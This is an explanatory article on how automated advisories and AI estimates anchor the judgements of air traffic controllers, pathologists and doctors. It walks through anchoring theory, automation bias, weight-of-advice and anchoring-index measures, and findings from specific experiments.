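# How automated suggestions anchor human judgement, and when they add to or reduce operators' work

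## What an automated advisory is and how it can become a reference point

An automated advisory is a recommendation from a computer system that a human operator may accept, change or reject. Air traffic controllers receive advisories that propose new headings or departure times, pathologists receive estimates of how much of a tissue sample is tumour, and people who label data receive draft labels to check. The operator makes the final decision in each case. Much of the argument for this arrangement is that the machine adds speed and consistency while the operator catches its mistakes. But psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's judgements tend to shift towards a number they have seen beforehand. An advisory may therefore influence an operator's judgement even when the operator is free to reject it.

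In an invented example, a controller has ten aircraft in her sector (the block of airspace in her charge) and would change the course of two if she worked alone. An advisory proposes course changes for six, including those two. She rejects two of the proposals and carries out the other four. She has made twice as many interventions (actions that an advisory proposes or an operator takes) as she would have made alone. Yet she may feel that she firmly corrected an overactive machine, because she rejected a third of its proposals.

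The advisory specified which aircraft to turn and by how much, and she could check that against her radar display one aircraft at a time. By proposing turns for six out of ten aircraft, it also implied how much action the traffic called for, which she had never asked the system. The pattern matters too, because six turns of five degrees suggest a sector that needs only small adjustments, while two large turns, or a mixture of turns, climbs and speed changes, suggest a different problem and a different normal way of solving it. Together, the count and pattern can supply a reference point, the level of action against which an operator judges whether a response is too little or too much. Without the advisory, four course changes might have struck this controller as a lot, but they look restrained compared with six.

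Each of her four turns may be defensible on its own. If they are excessive, it is only in total, and she can check each one carefully without ever considering the total.

### Where advisories sit among kinds of automation

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation as a device or system that performs all or part of a function that a human operator used to perform. Because this definition is broad, researchers usually sort automated systems by the stage of human work they support. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, use a widely adopted scheme of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. In air traffic control, a display that greys out irrelevant aircraft supports the first stage, and software that projects flight paths and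 flags two aircraft on course to meet supports the second. An advisory supports the third stage, choosing a response, because it suggests what to do. A system that sent the instruction to the pilot by itself would be carrying out the response, which is the fourth stage.

Manzey and colleagues built aids with different degrees of automation for an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, the simplest aid displayed a diagnosis and left the rest to the participant. Another also listed suitable actions, which the participant then had to carry out by hand. The most automated aid carried out the actions itself once the participant had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan. The aid that listed actions is clearly an advisory, and the most automated one is also an advisory until the participant gives that confirmation.

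At the choosing stage, systems differ in how far they narrow the choice. On the National Research Council's ten-level scale, a level 2 system offers a complete set of alternatives, level 3 reduces them to a few, level 4 suggests one, level 5 executes the suggestion if the human approves, and level 6 allows the human only a limited time to veto it. This difference affects how the output can serve as a reference point. A full menu of options for every aircraft implies very little about how many aircraft need attention, whereas one named action for each of six aircraft gives a definite count. SMART, the US Federal Aviation Administration's planning tool, also makes recommendations. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that local managers decide whether to implement its scheduling proposals.

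### Anchoring and the two main accounts of it

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the name anchoring to people's tendency to make estimates that lean towards the value they started from. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

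Experience does not seem to protect people from anchoring either. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe in *Anchoring effect* a study of trial judges who had more than 15 years of experience on average. Judges who considered a prosecutor's demand of 34 months passed sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months for the same crime, even though a computer science student had played the prosecutor.

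For advisories, the definition of anchoring needs a qualification. Anchoring is the shift of a judgement towards a value seen beforehand, *beyond what the information in that value justifies*. A number from a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any shift towards it is anchoring. An advisory is designed to be useful, so some shift towards its value may be justified, and only the excess is anchoring.

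Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. In later versions of this account, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose the controller would accept any plan with two, three or four course changes. She would stop at two if she started with none and added them, but at four if she started with the advisory's six and removed them.

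The rival account is the selective accessibility model, which Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016) defend in *Anchoring*. It holds that an anchor makes compatible information easier to recall. People consider whether the anchor might be right by looking for evidence that would fit it, which *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* describes as "positive hypothesis testing". A controller who wonders whether six aircraft really need turning would look for signs of trouble, such as a pilot who is slow to answer or a storm cell near a route. She would probably find some, and they would still be on her mind when she decided.

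Both the insufficient adjustment and selective accessibility accounts face serious objections. Mussweiler and colleagues object to the insufficient adjustment account on the grounds that people have no reason to adjust when the anchor is already plausible. The count in a competent advisory will usually be plausible. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the account's prediction that people with less time should stop nearer the anchor. Across four preregistered studies with 898 participants, time pressure made no detectable difference (a pooled correlation of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086). They also regard selective accessibility as falsified by other groups' work, though they still expect some revised adjustment model to succeed.

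The anchoring effect is better established than its explanations. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of a literature with 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for publication bias.

### How a count can act as an anchor

"Six" is only the length of a list, and nobody presents it to the controller as an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman allowed for this kind of case when they wrote that the formulation of a problem may suggest the starting point. In a similar case cited by Mussweiler and colleagues, Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents a ten-page booklet about a house and asked them to value it. The listing price was $83,900 in some booklets and $65,900 in others, and the valuations moved towards whichever price the agents had seen. The length of a list of proposals likewise reaches the controller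 as part of her working material and seems relevant to her task.

An operator may also draw an inference from the number of proposals a system shows. People generally assume that information they are given is meant to be informative, so she may think the designers probably would not have made the system show six proposals if two were enough. How reasonable this inference is depends on why the system shows six.

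There are reasons to doubt that an advisory's count anchors controllers, though. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* finds weaker or no effects for random numbers, for numbers that people come across incidentally, and for anchors on a different dimension from the judgement. The count is not random, and it lies on the same dimension as the controller's own number of interventions. But she doesn't explicitly compare the two and may never even think "six", which makes the count similar to an incidental number. Röseler and colleagues also found that anchoring was strong when participants typed in a number, but weaker or absent when they answered on a visual scale or chose between two options. The number of aircraft a controller turns results from a series of choices rather than from a number she types in.

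The controller could also make the same four turns without being influenced by the number of proposals. She would have made two of the six proposed turns anyway. If she judges each of the other four on its own merits and accepts it with a probability of one half, she makes four turns on average. Longer lists would still lead to more turns because they contain more proposals she might accept. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to keep one proposal the same and vary the number of others listed with it. If the count anchors her, a controller should accept the same unnecessary turn for the same aircraft more often in a list of six than in a list of three. General research on anchoring cannot establish whether she does.

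### Automation bias, complacency and justified reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which the operator follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Complacency is failing to monitor and check an automated function enough. The two overlap when an operator accepts advice without checking it. Manzey and colleagues distinguish this from cases in which the operator checks, finds contrary evidence and follows the advice anyway. In earlier studies they review, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid, and most of them had not fully checked it.

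People can be anchored even when they are not complacent and think for themselves. The controller in the example examined all six proposals and rejected two, but the advisory may still have changed how much action she considered normal. Some researchers treat anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that view but measures the two separately. In the study, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on view. The study counted automation bias when an expert gave up a correct unaided answer for the AI's wrong one, and measured the degree of anchoring by how much weight the AI's estimate had in the final answer.

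Justified reliance is the hardest of these to tell from anchoring, because an operator *should* move towards informative advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite a benchmark by which it is generally rational to move about halfway towards advice that is well intentioned and independent of one's own first estimate. The controller moved from two interventions to four when the advisory proposed six, so she covered half the distance, a share that researchers call the weight of advice. Her adjustment was rational by that benchmark, so the example as it stands is not evidence of anchoring.

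Simple statistics show what the verdict turns on. If two estimates have independent errors and neither errs systematically in one direction, the most accurate combination gives the advice the weight

w = V₁ / (V₁ + V₂),

where V₁ is the variance of the operator's errors and V₂ the variance of the advisory's. Equal variances give one half. If the advisory's variance were a third of the controller's, the right weight would be three quarters, and she should have turned five aircraft. But suppose the designers had set a generous safety margin, so that the system proposes about three times as many turns as the traffic requires. The advisory then errs systematically, the formula no longer applies, and a controller who knew about the margin would divide six by three and stay at two. Her behaviour is identical in all these cases. Only the quality of the advisory differs, and an observer who does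 not know that quality cannot say whether she relied on it too much.

The same difficulty affects the evidence on time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave more weight to the AI's figure when time was short. This need not conflict with the null results of Röseler and colleagues, because pathologists in a hurry make worse estimates and so have more reason to rely on advice, which doesn't apply when the number they are given is arbitrary.

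### Task load and workload

Task load is the demand placed on an operator, such as the number of decisions required in a fixed period. Workload is the effort the operator experiences in meeting that demand. Some models mentioned by the National Research Council instead define workload as the ratio of the time a task requires to the time available, which is closer to what task load means here. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire on which people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, either unweighted or weighted toward the scales the person considers most important for the task.

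Despite its name, then, the questionnaire measures workload. Workload and task load can move in opposite directions. The controller with the advisory has six proposals to assess and four radio instructions to give instead of two. She could still report less effort at the end of the hour if the advisory spares her the search for conflicts, which may be the tiring part.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

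Laboratory and online experiments assign people to conditions at random, so they can show that a feature of a suggestion causes a change in behaviour. They can also be large. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures presented as an AI's extractions from company reports, and found that participants made fewer corrections when each correction required extra work. Experimenters can also use arbitrary numbers, which participants have no good reason to rely on. But these experiments differ from the settings of interest. Online workers have little at stake and no professional routine to fall back on, and an arbitrary number is a poor model of advice from a system that is usually right. Studies of practitioners, such as the one with 28 pathologists, test people with the relevant expertise, but their estimates are less precise because they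 have so few participants.

Simulator studies have trained operators manage moving simulated traffic, where one turn changes the next conflict, and can record both interventions and workload. The National Research Council recommended human-in-the-loop simulation, with careful experimental design, for evaluating such new tools. But participants know that nobody will come to harm, and a session of an hour or two reveals little about habits that take months to form. Trials of interface changes can show whether a new display reduces a suggestion's influence, but they must also measure accuracy to show whether operators have stopped following bad advice or good advice.

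Records from systems in daily use cover long periods and decisions with real consequences, which the experiments lack. However, they seldom include what the operator would have done alone, the "two" in the example of the ten aircraft. A log might show that controllers accept nine proposals in ten, but this could result from anchoring, automation bias or an advisory that is right nine times in ten.

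## Measuring how far a suggestion pulls a judgement

To measure how far a suggestion moved someone's judgement, a researcher has to know what that person would have judged without it. Researchers can ask people for a judgement before showing them the suggestion, or they can randomly assign different suggestions to different people. Each approach has its own standard measure.

### The weight of advice

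Studies of advice usually have three steps: a participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final − first) / (advice − first).

Without the advisory, the controller with ten aircraft would have changed two courses. The advisory proposed changing six, and she changed four. The weight she gave the advisory is (4 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own number, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the advisory's.

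The ratio can also fall outside this range. If the six proposals had irritated her into making only one turn, her weight would be (1 − 2) / (6 − 2) = −0.25, and if she had made seven, it would be 1.25. An operator who distrusts a system may move in the opposite direction from its advice, and one who takes its list as a sign of wider trouble may do more than it proposes.

The measure fails when the advice lies close to the first estimate. Suppose a pathologist puts the share of tumour cells in an image at 40% and the AI's figure is 41%. She looks again and settles on 45%, for reasons unrelated to the AI's figure. Her weight of advice is 5. If she had settled on 35%, it would have been −5, and if the AI's figure had been 40%, the ratio would have been undefined because its denominator would be zero. Ordinary wavering can therefore look like a large effect of the advice. Counts of interventions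 are especially prone to this because the numbers are small. For example, if a controller first plans two turns and an advisory proposes three, the weight of advice can only be a whole number.

In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) asked 157 general practitioners to estimate the risk of colorectal cancer in 20 invented patients, then showed them the figure from an established risk calculator and let them answer again. As researchers usually do, they left out responses where the doctor's first estimate equalled the calculator's (7% of 3,140), and set weights that fell outside the range to 0 or 1 (another 3%). The mean weight was 0.54, but only 12% of responses landed near the midpoint between the doctor's first estimate and the calculator's figure. Doctors kept their first estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's figure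 in 27%.

Moving stray values to 0 or 1 can hide how strongly some people reacted. Rosbach and colleagues therefore described their pathologists' answers with a variant that cannot leave the range:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|).

This measure ignores direction, however. The irritated controller who dropped from two turns to one would score 1 / (5 + 1), or about 0.17, as if she had moved slightly towards the advisory.

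### Using regression instead of a ratio

For their statistical tests, Rosbach and colleagues avoided dividing altogether. The weight-of-advice formula can be rearranged so that the final estimate is a weighted average of the other two:

final = (1 − w) × first + w × advice.

They then fitted a similar equation to all 560 assisted answers at once:

final = b₀ + b₁ × first + b₂ × advice + participant's offset + error.

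Here b₂ is the average weight of the AI's figure, and the offset allows for a pathologist who habitually estimates high or low. When the advice equals the first estimate, the answer no longer produces an infinite value, but it gives little information about which of the two mattered. The fitted weights were 0.55 for the pathologists' own estimates and 0.44 for the AI's. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, recommend this kind of regression for anchoring studies too, partly because ratios tie researchers to one experimental procedure.

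Regression results are also hard to interpret, because a pathologist and an AI that examine the same images tend to give high figures for the same ones. The more closely their figures agree, the harder it is to tell which influenced the final answer.

A bigger problem is that the pathologists gave their unaided and assisted answers two weeks apart, and people who judge the same image twice rarely give the same figure. If they all ignored the AI, the images varied widely, and their errors were as large as the AI's but completely unrelated between the two occasions, the first estimate and the AI's figure would be equally good clues to the true percentage. The second estimate would also follow the true percentage, so the regression would give the first estimate and the AI's figure a weight of about 0.5 each, even though the AI had no influence. Real errors partly persist between occasions, so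 the distortion should be smaller. But the study had no group that estimated twice without the AI, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.44 is due to the AI's influence.

The general practitioners revised each answer straight away, with their first estimate on the screen, so their answers were much less likely to drift. But people may also anchor on their own first estimate, which Pálfi and colleagues list among the explanations for why people often take too little advice. A study that asks for a first estimate may therefore understate how far an advisory pulls an operator who sees it before forming a view.

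The weight can also vary for the same person or system, depending on how far the suggestion is from the person's first estimate, so a weight measured at one distance may not hold at another. In the same doctors' data, each extra percentage point between the doctor's estimate and the calculator's went with an average of 0.67 points of extra revision, more than the mean weight of 0.54. The rate was 0.78 for very small gaps and fell as the gap widened. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reviews earlier experiments in which people also gave less weight to more distant advice.

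### Comparing groups that saw different suggestions

The between-group approach needs no first estimate from the people it tests. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, had a calibration group estimate uncertain quantities without seeing an anchor. They set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of these answers and the high anchor at the 85th, so both were numbers that some people would give unprompted. Other participants judged whether the true value was higher or lower than an anchor, then gave their own estimate. The calibration group had 53 students and the anchored group 103, according to the summary in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments to test AI agents as simulated participants.

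The anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' typical answers divided by the difference between their anchors:

(median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

It is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the answers differ by as much as the anchors do. As an invented example, one group of controllers sees an advisory with two interventions and another group, with the same traffic, sees one with six. They make 2.8 and 4.4 interventions on average, so the index is 1.6 / 4 = 0.4. (Means work better than medians here, because the median of a small count jumps from one whole number to the next.)

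*Fooling with facts* (2019) reports that Jacowitz and Kahneman's own average index was 0.49. The wheel-of-fortune medians of 25 and 45, from anchors of 10 and 65, give 0.36. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, includes a similar question about African countries in the United Nations, with anchors of 12 and 65. The mean answers were 26.4 and 48.2, an index of 0.41. But for its question about the height of the tallest redwood, with anchors of 85 and 1,000 feet, the means were 165 and 839 feet, an index of 0.74. An index of 0.4 from one task is therefore no guide to what to expect in another. The choice of anchors also matters. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, the shift grew as anchors moved further from people's first estimates, then levelled off, and anchors above those estimates had more effect than anchors below.

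The index also doesn't show which anchor caused the effect. The experiment needs a third group that saw no suggestion to show that. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* gives a separate index for each anchor, dividing the distance between the anchored group and the control group by the distance between the anchor and the control group. If controllers without an advisory averaged 2.8 interventions, the index would be 0 for the short list and (4.4 − 2.8) / (6 − 2.8) = 0.5 for the long list, so the long list would account for the whole effect. The study had no control estimates and used an official disease rate instead, which mixes people's ordinary errors with the anchor's effect. Comparing controllers who see advisories with an ideal solution, rather than with unaided controllers, would be the same mistake.

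With lists of proposals, the index also cannot separate anchoring from the effect of offering more acceptable proposals. If controllers judged each of the longer list's four extra proposals on its merits and accepted 40% of them, they would make 1.6 extra interventions, and the index would again be 0.4.

### How much weight advice deserves

The benchmark for a measured weight is the best weight, V₁ / (V₁ + V₂), in which V₁ is the variance of the person's errors and V₂ that of the adviser's. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, show that when the errors are independent and centred on the true value, it minimises the variance of the combined estimate. For a weight w, that variance is

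(1 − w)² V₁ + w² V₂.

Suppose the system's typical error is half the person's, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The variances are then 1 and 4, and the best weight on the system's answer is 4 / 5 = 0.8. Someone who splits the difference with that system is relying on it too little. Her estimate has an error variance of 1.25, compared with 1.0 if she copied the system's answer and 0.8 if she used the best weight.

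People seldom know these variances, so Bednarik and Schultze also examine what happens when people misjudge them. Suppose this person overrates her own accuracy relative to the system's by a factor of three. She then gives the advice a weight of about 0.57, and the error variance of her combined estimate is about 1.06, still far below the 4 she would have had alone. A measured weight can fall well short of the ideal without much loss of accuracy, and a small departure from the formula is weak evidence of bad judgement.

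The assumption that errors are independent is harder to justify, because a controller and an advisory that work from the same radar data may make the same mistakes. If both are equally accurate, the best weight on the advisory remains 0.5 even when their errors are correlated. If the controller's errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the advisory's have a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.5 raises the best weight from 0.8 to 1, because the controller's estimate no longer adds useful information.

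The formula also requires a true value. An image has a definite percentage of tumour cells, but there may be several safe ways to handle ten aircraft, with different numbers of turns. How much weight an advisory's count should get therefore depends on how we define the correct count, for instance as the fewest interventions that keep the aircraft safely apart.

### Separating information from anchoring

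*Assimilation to External Cues*, by Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, groups anchoring and advice taking as cases where an outside value pulls estimates towards it. An experimenter has to control how much information that value carries to tell the two apart.

The cleanest method is to use a suggestion that carries no information, so that the best weight to give it is zero. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments* (2007) reports an experiment in which doctors judged the chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, after seeing an irrelevant anchor. Their average estimate was 23% with a low anchor and 53% with a high one, yet the two groups did not differ in the treatments they chose. Advisories could likewise shift a controller's impression of how much action her sector needs without changing the number of aircraft she turns, so a study should record both.

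Anchors that carry some information tend to produce larger shifts, which are also harder to interpret. *Fooling with facts* reports an average index of 0.61 in an online forecasting experiment with 13,000 predictions. The hints usually included facts about past outcomes. The paper attributes the high index partly to the hints' apparent relevance, and some of the shift was presumably reasonable.

Another option is to randomise what a credible system proposes, for example by showing a controller either two proposals or six for the same traffic. Any difference between the groups must then come from the list, but it does not show that the controllers were wrong to be influenced. A controller who has learned that the system is usually right has good reason to follow it, and she does not know that today's list was chosen at random.

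To measure the excess, the experimenter also has to control the system's record. Participants could practise with feedback until they knew how large the system's errors usually were. If that record justified a weight of 0.2 and participants gave the system 0.5, the extra 0.3 might be due to anchoring. A second group could practise with a less accurate version, to check that participants give it less weight, as they should.

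People give more weight to advice when the adviser seems better. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 effect sizes from 17,296 people and found average weights of 32%, 37% and 48% for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality. A weight of 32% would be best for an adviser whose error variance was about twice one's own, so giving that much weight to an apparently poor adviser is not necessarily a sign of anchoring.

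### Measuring the pull of a pattern

The weight of advice and the anchoring index both compare amounts, so neither can detect when a controller makes her usual number of turns but turns different aircraft. Counting the overlap between advised and actual interventions can detect this change.

In a hypothetical case with ten aircraft, the advisory proposes turning six and the controller turns four. If she picked her four at random, each would have a 6 in 10 chance of being on the advisory's list, so the expected overlap would be 4 × 6 / 10 = 2.4. All four would be on the list about 7% of the time.

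But controllers turn the aircraft that are in conflict rather than picking at random, and a competent advisory lists the same ones. Chance is therefore too low a baseline, and the study needs a comparison group that handled the same traffic without seeing the advisory. Suppose the controllers in this group also turned four aircraft each, and an average of 3.2 of the four were on the advisory's list. If the group with the advisory averaged 3.6, its overlap exceeded chance by 1.2 aircraft, but the advisory can account for only 0.4 of that. The other 0.8 reflects the fact that controllers and the advisory both select aircraft in conflict.

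Overlap depends on how many interventions people make, so a comparison between two groups is easiest to interpret when both make the same number. The controller in the original example would have turned two aircraft on her own but turned four with the advisory, and every one was on the advisory's list. The share of her turns that matched the advisory was 100% in both cases, although the number of turns had doubled.

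A stricter count could require the type of intervention to match as well as the aircraft. If controllers chose at random between headings, altitudes and speeds, with each equally likely, the overlap expected by chance in the illustration would fall from 2.4 to 0.8. The count could also require the intervention to come within, say, a minute of the proposed time. How controllers handle aircraft that the advisory never mentioned might be better evidence of a shifted reference point. If the advisory listed only altitude changes and controllers then used altitude changes more often for other aircraft too, accepting individual proposals could not explain the increase.

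### What response times add

None of these measures shows how a suggestion pulls a judgement. An operator might favour a proposal before looking at the traffic, settle for less evidence than usual, or interpret the evidence differently because of the proposal. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with evidence-accumulation models, which use both each decision and the time it took.

In one common version, the linear ballistic accumulator, evidence for "agree" and evidence for "disagree" build up separately, each at a constant rate, and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. The starting point represents any leaning before the evidence, the threshold represents caution, and the rate reflects how strongly the evidence favours that response. The model also allows a little time for seeing the screen and pressing the key.

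For example, suppose an advisory is wrong. Evidence for disagreeing rises at 8 units a second, evidence for agreeing rises at 5, and both thresholds are 10. If both start from zero, "disagree" reaches its threshold first, after 1.25 seconds. If "agree" has a head start of 4 units, it needs only 6 more and gets there first, after 1.2 seconds, so the operator accepts the bad advice. If both thresholds are raised to 14, "disagree" takes 1.75 seconds and "agree" takes 2, so the operator responds more slowly but avoids the mistake. In the full model, starting points and rates also vary from trial to trial, so it predicts a spread of response times, and researchers look for the settings that best reproduce the spread they observed.

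van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, applied this model to two online experiments with 46 analysed participants in each. The participants were members of the public. They saw X-rays with a verdict above each, "fractured" or "not fractured", and pressed a key to agree or disagree. In one block of trials the verdict supposedly came from an AI. In another it came from people, described as other participants in one experiment and as trained radiologists in the other. The advice was right about 65% of the time when the people were other participants and 60% of the time when they were radiologists.

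People took 90 milliseconds longer over AI advice than over advice from other participants, and 47 milliseconds longer than over advice from radiologists. The proportion of advice they accepted hardly differed. There was no reliable difference between AI and other participants, and the difference between AI and radiologists appeared only for X-rays without a fracture, where participants agreed with correct human advice 92% of the time and with correct AI advice 88% of the time. In the model, the delay came from a higher threshold for AI advice, meaning people were somewhat more cautious with it, while the rate at which they took in evidence was practically identical. The support for a higher threshold is stronger in the experiment with other participants, where its estimated probability ranged from 82% to 99% across the four combinations of correct or incorrect advice and agreement or disagreement.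 With radiologists it ranged from 31% to 83%.

van Maanen and colleagues also report a head start for agreeing, between 5 and 30 times as large as the difference between AI and human advice. This would be the closest thing in the model to an anchor, though with advice that is right more often than not, some leaning towards agreement is sensible. The estimates do not fit the interpretation neatly, however. A leaning that exists before someone examines an X-ray cannot depend on whether the advice turns out to be right. Yet against other participants, agreement had a large advantage when the advice was wrong and only a slight one when it was right. Against radiologists, the response with the shorter distance to its threshold was the *mistaken* one in both cases: agreeing with wrong advice and disagreeing with right advice. That looks more like a way for the model to accommodate quick errors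 than a steady preference for agreeing.

The experiments had no condition without advice, which would have been hard to include because participants could only agree or disagree with a verdict. They compare two sources of advice but do not measure how far either one pulled people from what they would have decided alone. Participants also judged only one verdict at a time. A researcher could apply the model to a list of proposals by fitting it to each acceptance and rejection, then testing whether longer lists give agreement a larger head start or lower the threshold.

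## Experiments with one suggestion at a time

People who see a single figure from an AI or a calculator generally move their own estimate between a third and a little over half of the way towards it. Researchers have found shifts of this size among pathologists, general practitioners and people who follow sport, but they disagree about whether the shifts are too large or too small. That depends on how good the figure was, which varied widely between experiments.

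### How far pathologists and doctors move

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 participants, of whom 25 were pathologists and 15 had worked in the field for more than 15 years. Each judged 20 images with and without the AI. The AI was a working system, so its mistakes were real. It was trained on breast cancer images, and the researchers also gave it images from other collections, including bowel cancer. About half of its results were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. The screen marked the cells the AI had detected, so participants could partly check the figure it gave.

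The experts' average error was about 14.4 percentage points when they worked alone and 12.0 with the AI. Everyone worked alone in the first round, so part of the gain may come from seeing the images a second time. The experts gave the AI's estimates an average weight of 0.44, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as a moderate anchoring effect. But the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's unaided estimate in 297 cases and further from it in 234, which suggests that the two were about equally accurate. If so, the best weight for the AI was roughly half, and the average doesn't clearly show that the experts relied on it too much.

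An average can hide people who follow good and bad advice alike, so Rosbach and colleagues also fitted their equation to the two sets of cases separately. Where the AI was closer to the truth, its figure had a weight of 0.74 and the expert's estimate 0.26. Where the AI was further from the truth, the weights were 0.30 and 0.64. The researchers conclude that experts gave poor advice less weight but could not ignore it.

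This comparison probably exaggerates how well the experts told good advice from bad. Suppose the true percentage is 40, an expert first says 60 and the AI says 45. If she looks again two weeks later, ignores the AI and says 45, she will appear to have adopted its advice completely. Cases like hers are counted as good advice because the AI looks good next to a first estimate that is far off. People who were far off the first time also usually do better the second time, even if they ignore the AI. The weight of 0.30 for poor advice may also come partly from drift between the two rounds.

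Errors in the percentage matter most near a cut-off. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and a pathologist who overestimates the percentage in a sample below that level may cause a false negative result. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often experts switched to the AI's side of the cut-off when their unaided estimate had been on the other side. Of the 560 assisted answers, 29 changed from wrong to right in this way. Another 38 changed from right to wrong, which the study reports as an automation bias rate of about 7%.

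The AI reduced the average error, but experts who crossed the cut-off to agree with it were wrong slightly more often than right. The difference between 29 and 38 is small enough to be chance. Some of these experts would also have crossed the cut-off on a second look without the AI. The 7% is a share of all assisted answers, including those where the AI was right, so it doesn't measure how often an expert who starts out right switches to agree with a wrong AI.

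Pálfi and colleagues had found a similar average weight in an earlier paper, from 2022, but reached the opposite conclusion. The general practitioners in their study had 14 years of experience on average. They estimated the risk of colorectal cancer for invented patients, whose calculated risks ranged from 0.6% to 57%, with half below about 4%. The doctors' first estimates differed from the calculator's by 16.5 percentage points on average. After seeing its figure, they moved about 10 points towards it, and they moved away from it in only 0.3% of responses. Doctors had to retype their first estimate to keep it, so keeping it saved no effort.

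The doctors' mean weight of 0.54 means that, on average, they moved about halfway from their own estimates to the calculator's. Rosbach and colleagues cite this as a moderate anchoring effect. Pálfi and colleagues say it shows that doctors took too little advice, because the best weight was probably close to 1. The calculator's developers had used the records of 2.5 million patients, and the doctors had to estimate the same quantity as the calculator, which was how many of 100 patients with the same symptoms and risk factors would have colorectal cancer.

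This argument is stronger for the experiment than for a real consultation. In the experiment, the calculator used almost everything in the case descriptions that was relevant to the cancer risk. A doctor seeing a patient in person may know that he rarely complains, or notice that he looks much worse than last month. Her estimate then reflects information that the calculator lacks, so it deserves some weight.

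If doctors decide how much weight to give a calculator's estimate by judging its quality, information about its quality should change how far they move their own estimates. Half the doctors read how the developers had built the calculator and how well it performed. In about 90% of comparisons, it gave a patient with cancer a higher risk than a patient without. These doctors moved only 0.4 percentage points further than the others (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.9). Pálfi and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the doctors already trusted such calculators. If so, the experiment could not show what happens when operators learn that a system is better or worse than they had assumed.

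### Time pressure, experience and confidence

The pathologists judged half of the images in each round under a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight they gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The measure of reliance limited to values between 0 and 1 also rose, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

Some of this extra reliance was reasonable, since the countdown raised the experts' average unaided error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. The measured increase in reliance could also be partly an artefact of the regression. A hurried first estimate predicts the same expert's final answer less well, so the regression tends to attribute more of that answer to the AI.

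Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to produce more changes from right to wrong, but they found 19 with the countdown and 19 without it. The errors in these answers averaged 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and the researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But the difference of 8.4 points could easily be chance, because with so few answers and such varied errors, its standard error is about 6, even if we treat all the answers as independent. A countdown on every image is also unlike a busy day in a laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of cases and the pathologist can decide which ones to hurry.

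More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues grouped experience into four bands, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each band, or 0.18 between people with less than 5 years of experience and people with more than 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band. Experience may help people resist a bad suggestion, but experts who make smaller errors have less to gain from advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced staff may make too little use of an accurate system.

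Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, and the general practitioners likewise changed their estimates less when they had given a narrow range around their first one. We would expect both results if people seek help where they feel unsure. However, pathologists who were more confident in their assisted answers had relied on the AI more.

The link between confidence in the assisted answer and reliance is harder to explain. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI follow it more. But people may also become confident *because* their answer agrees with the AI's. The doctors' data fit this second explanation. After the doctors saw the calculator's figure, their ranges narrowed from 18.5 to 16.0 percentage points on average, and narrowed more when the figure was close to their own. So an operator's confidence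 in a decision made with an advisory on screen is weak evidence that she checked the advisory.

### Whether an AI label changes the pull

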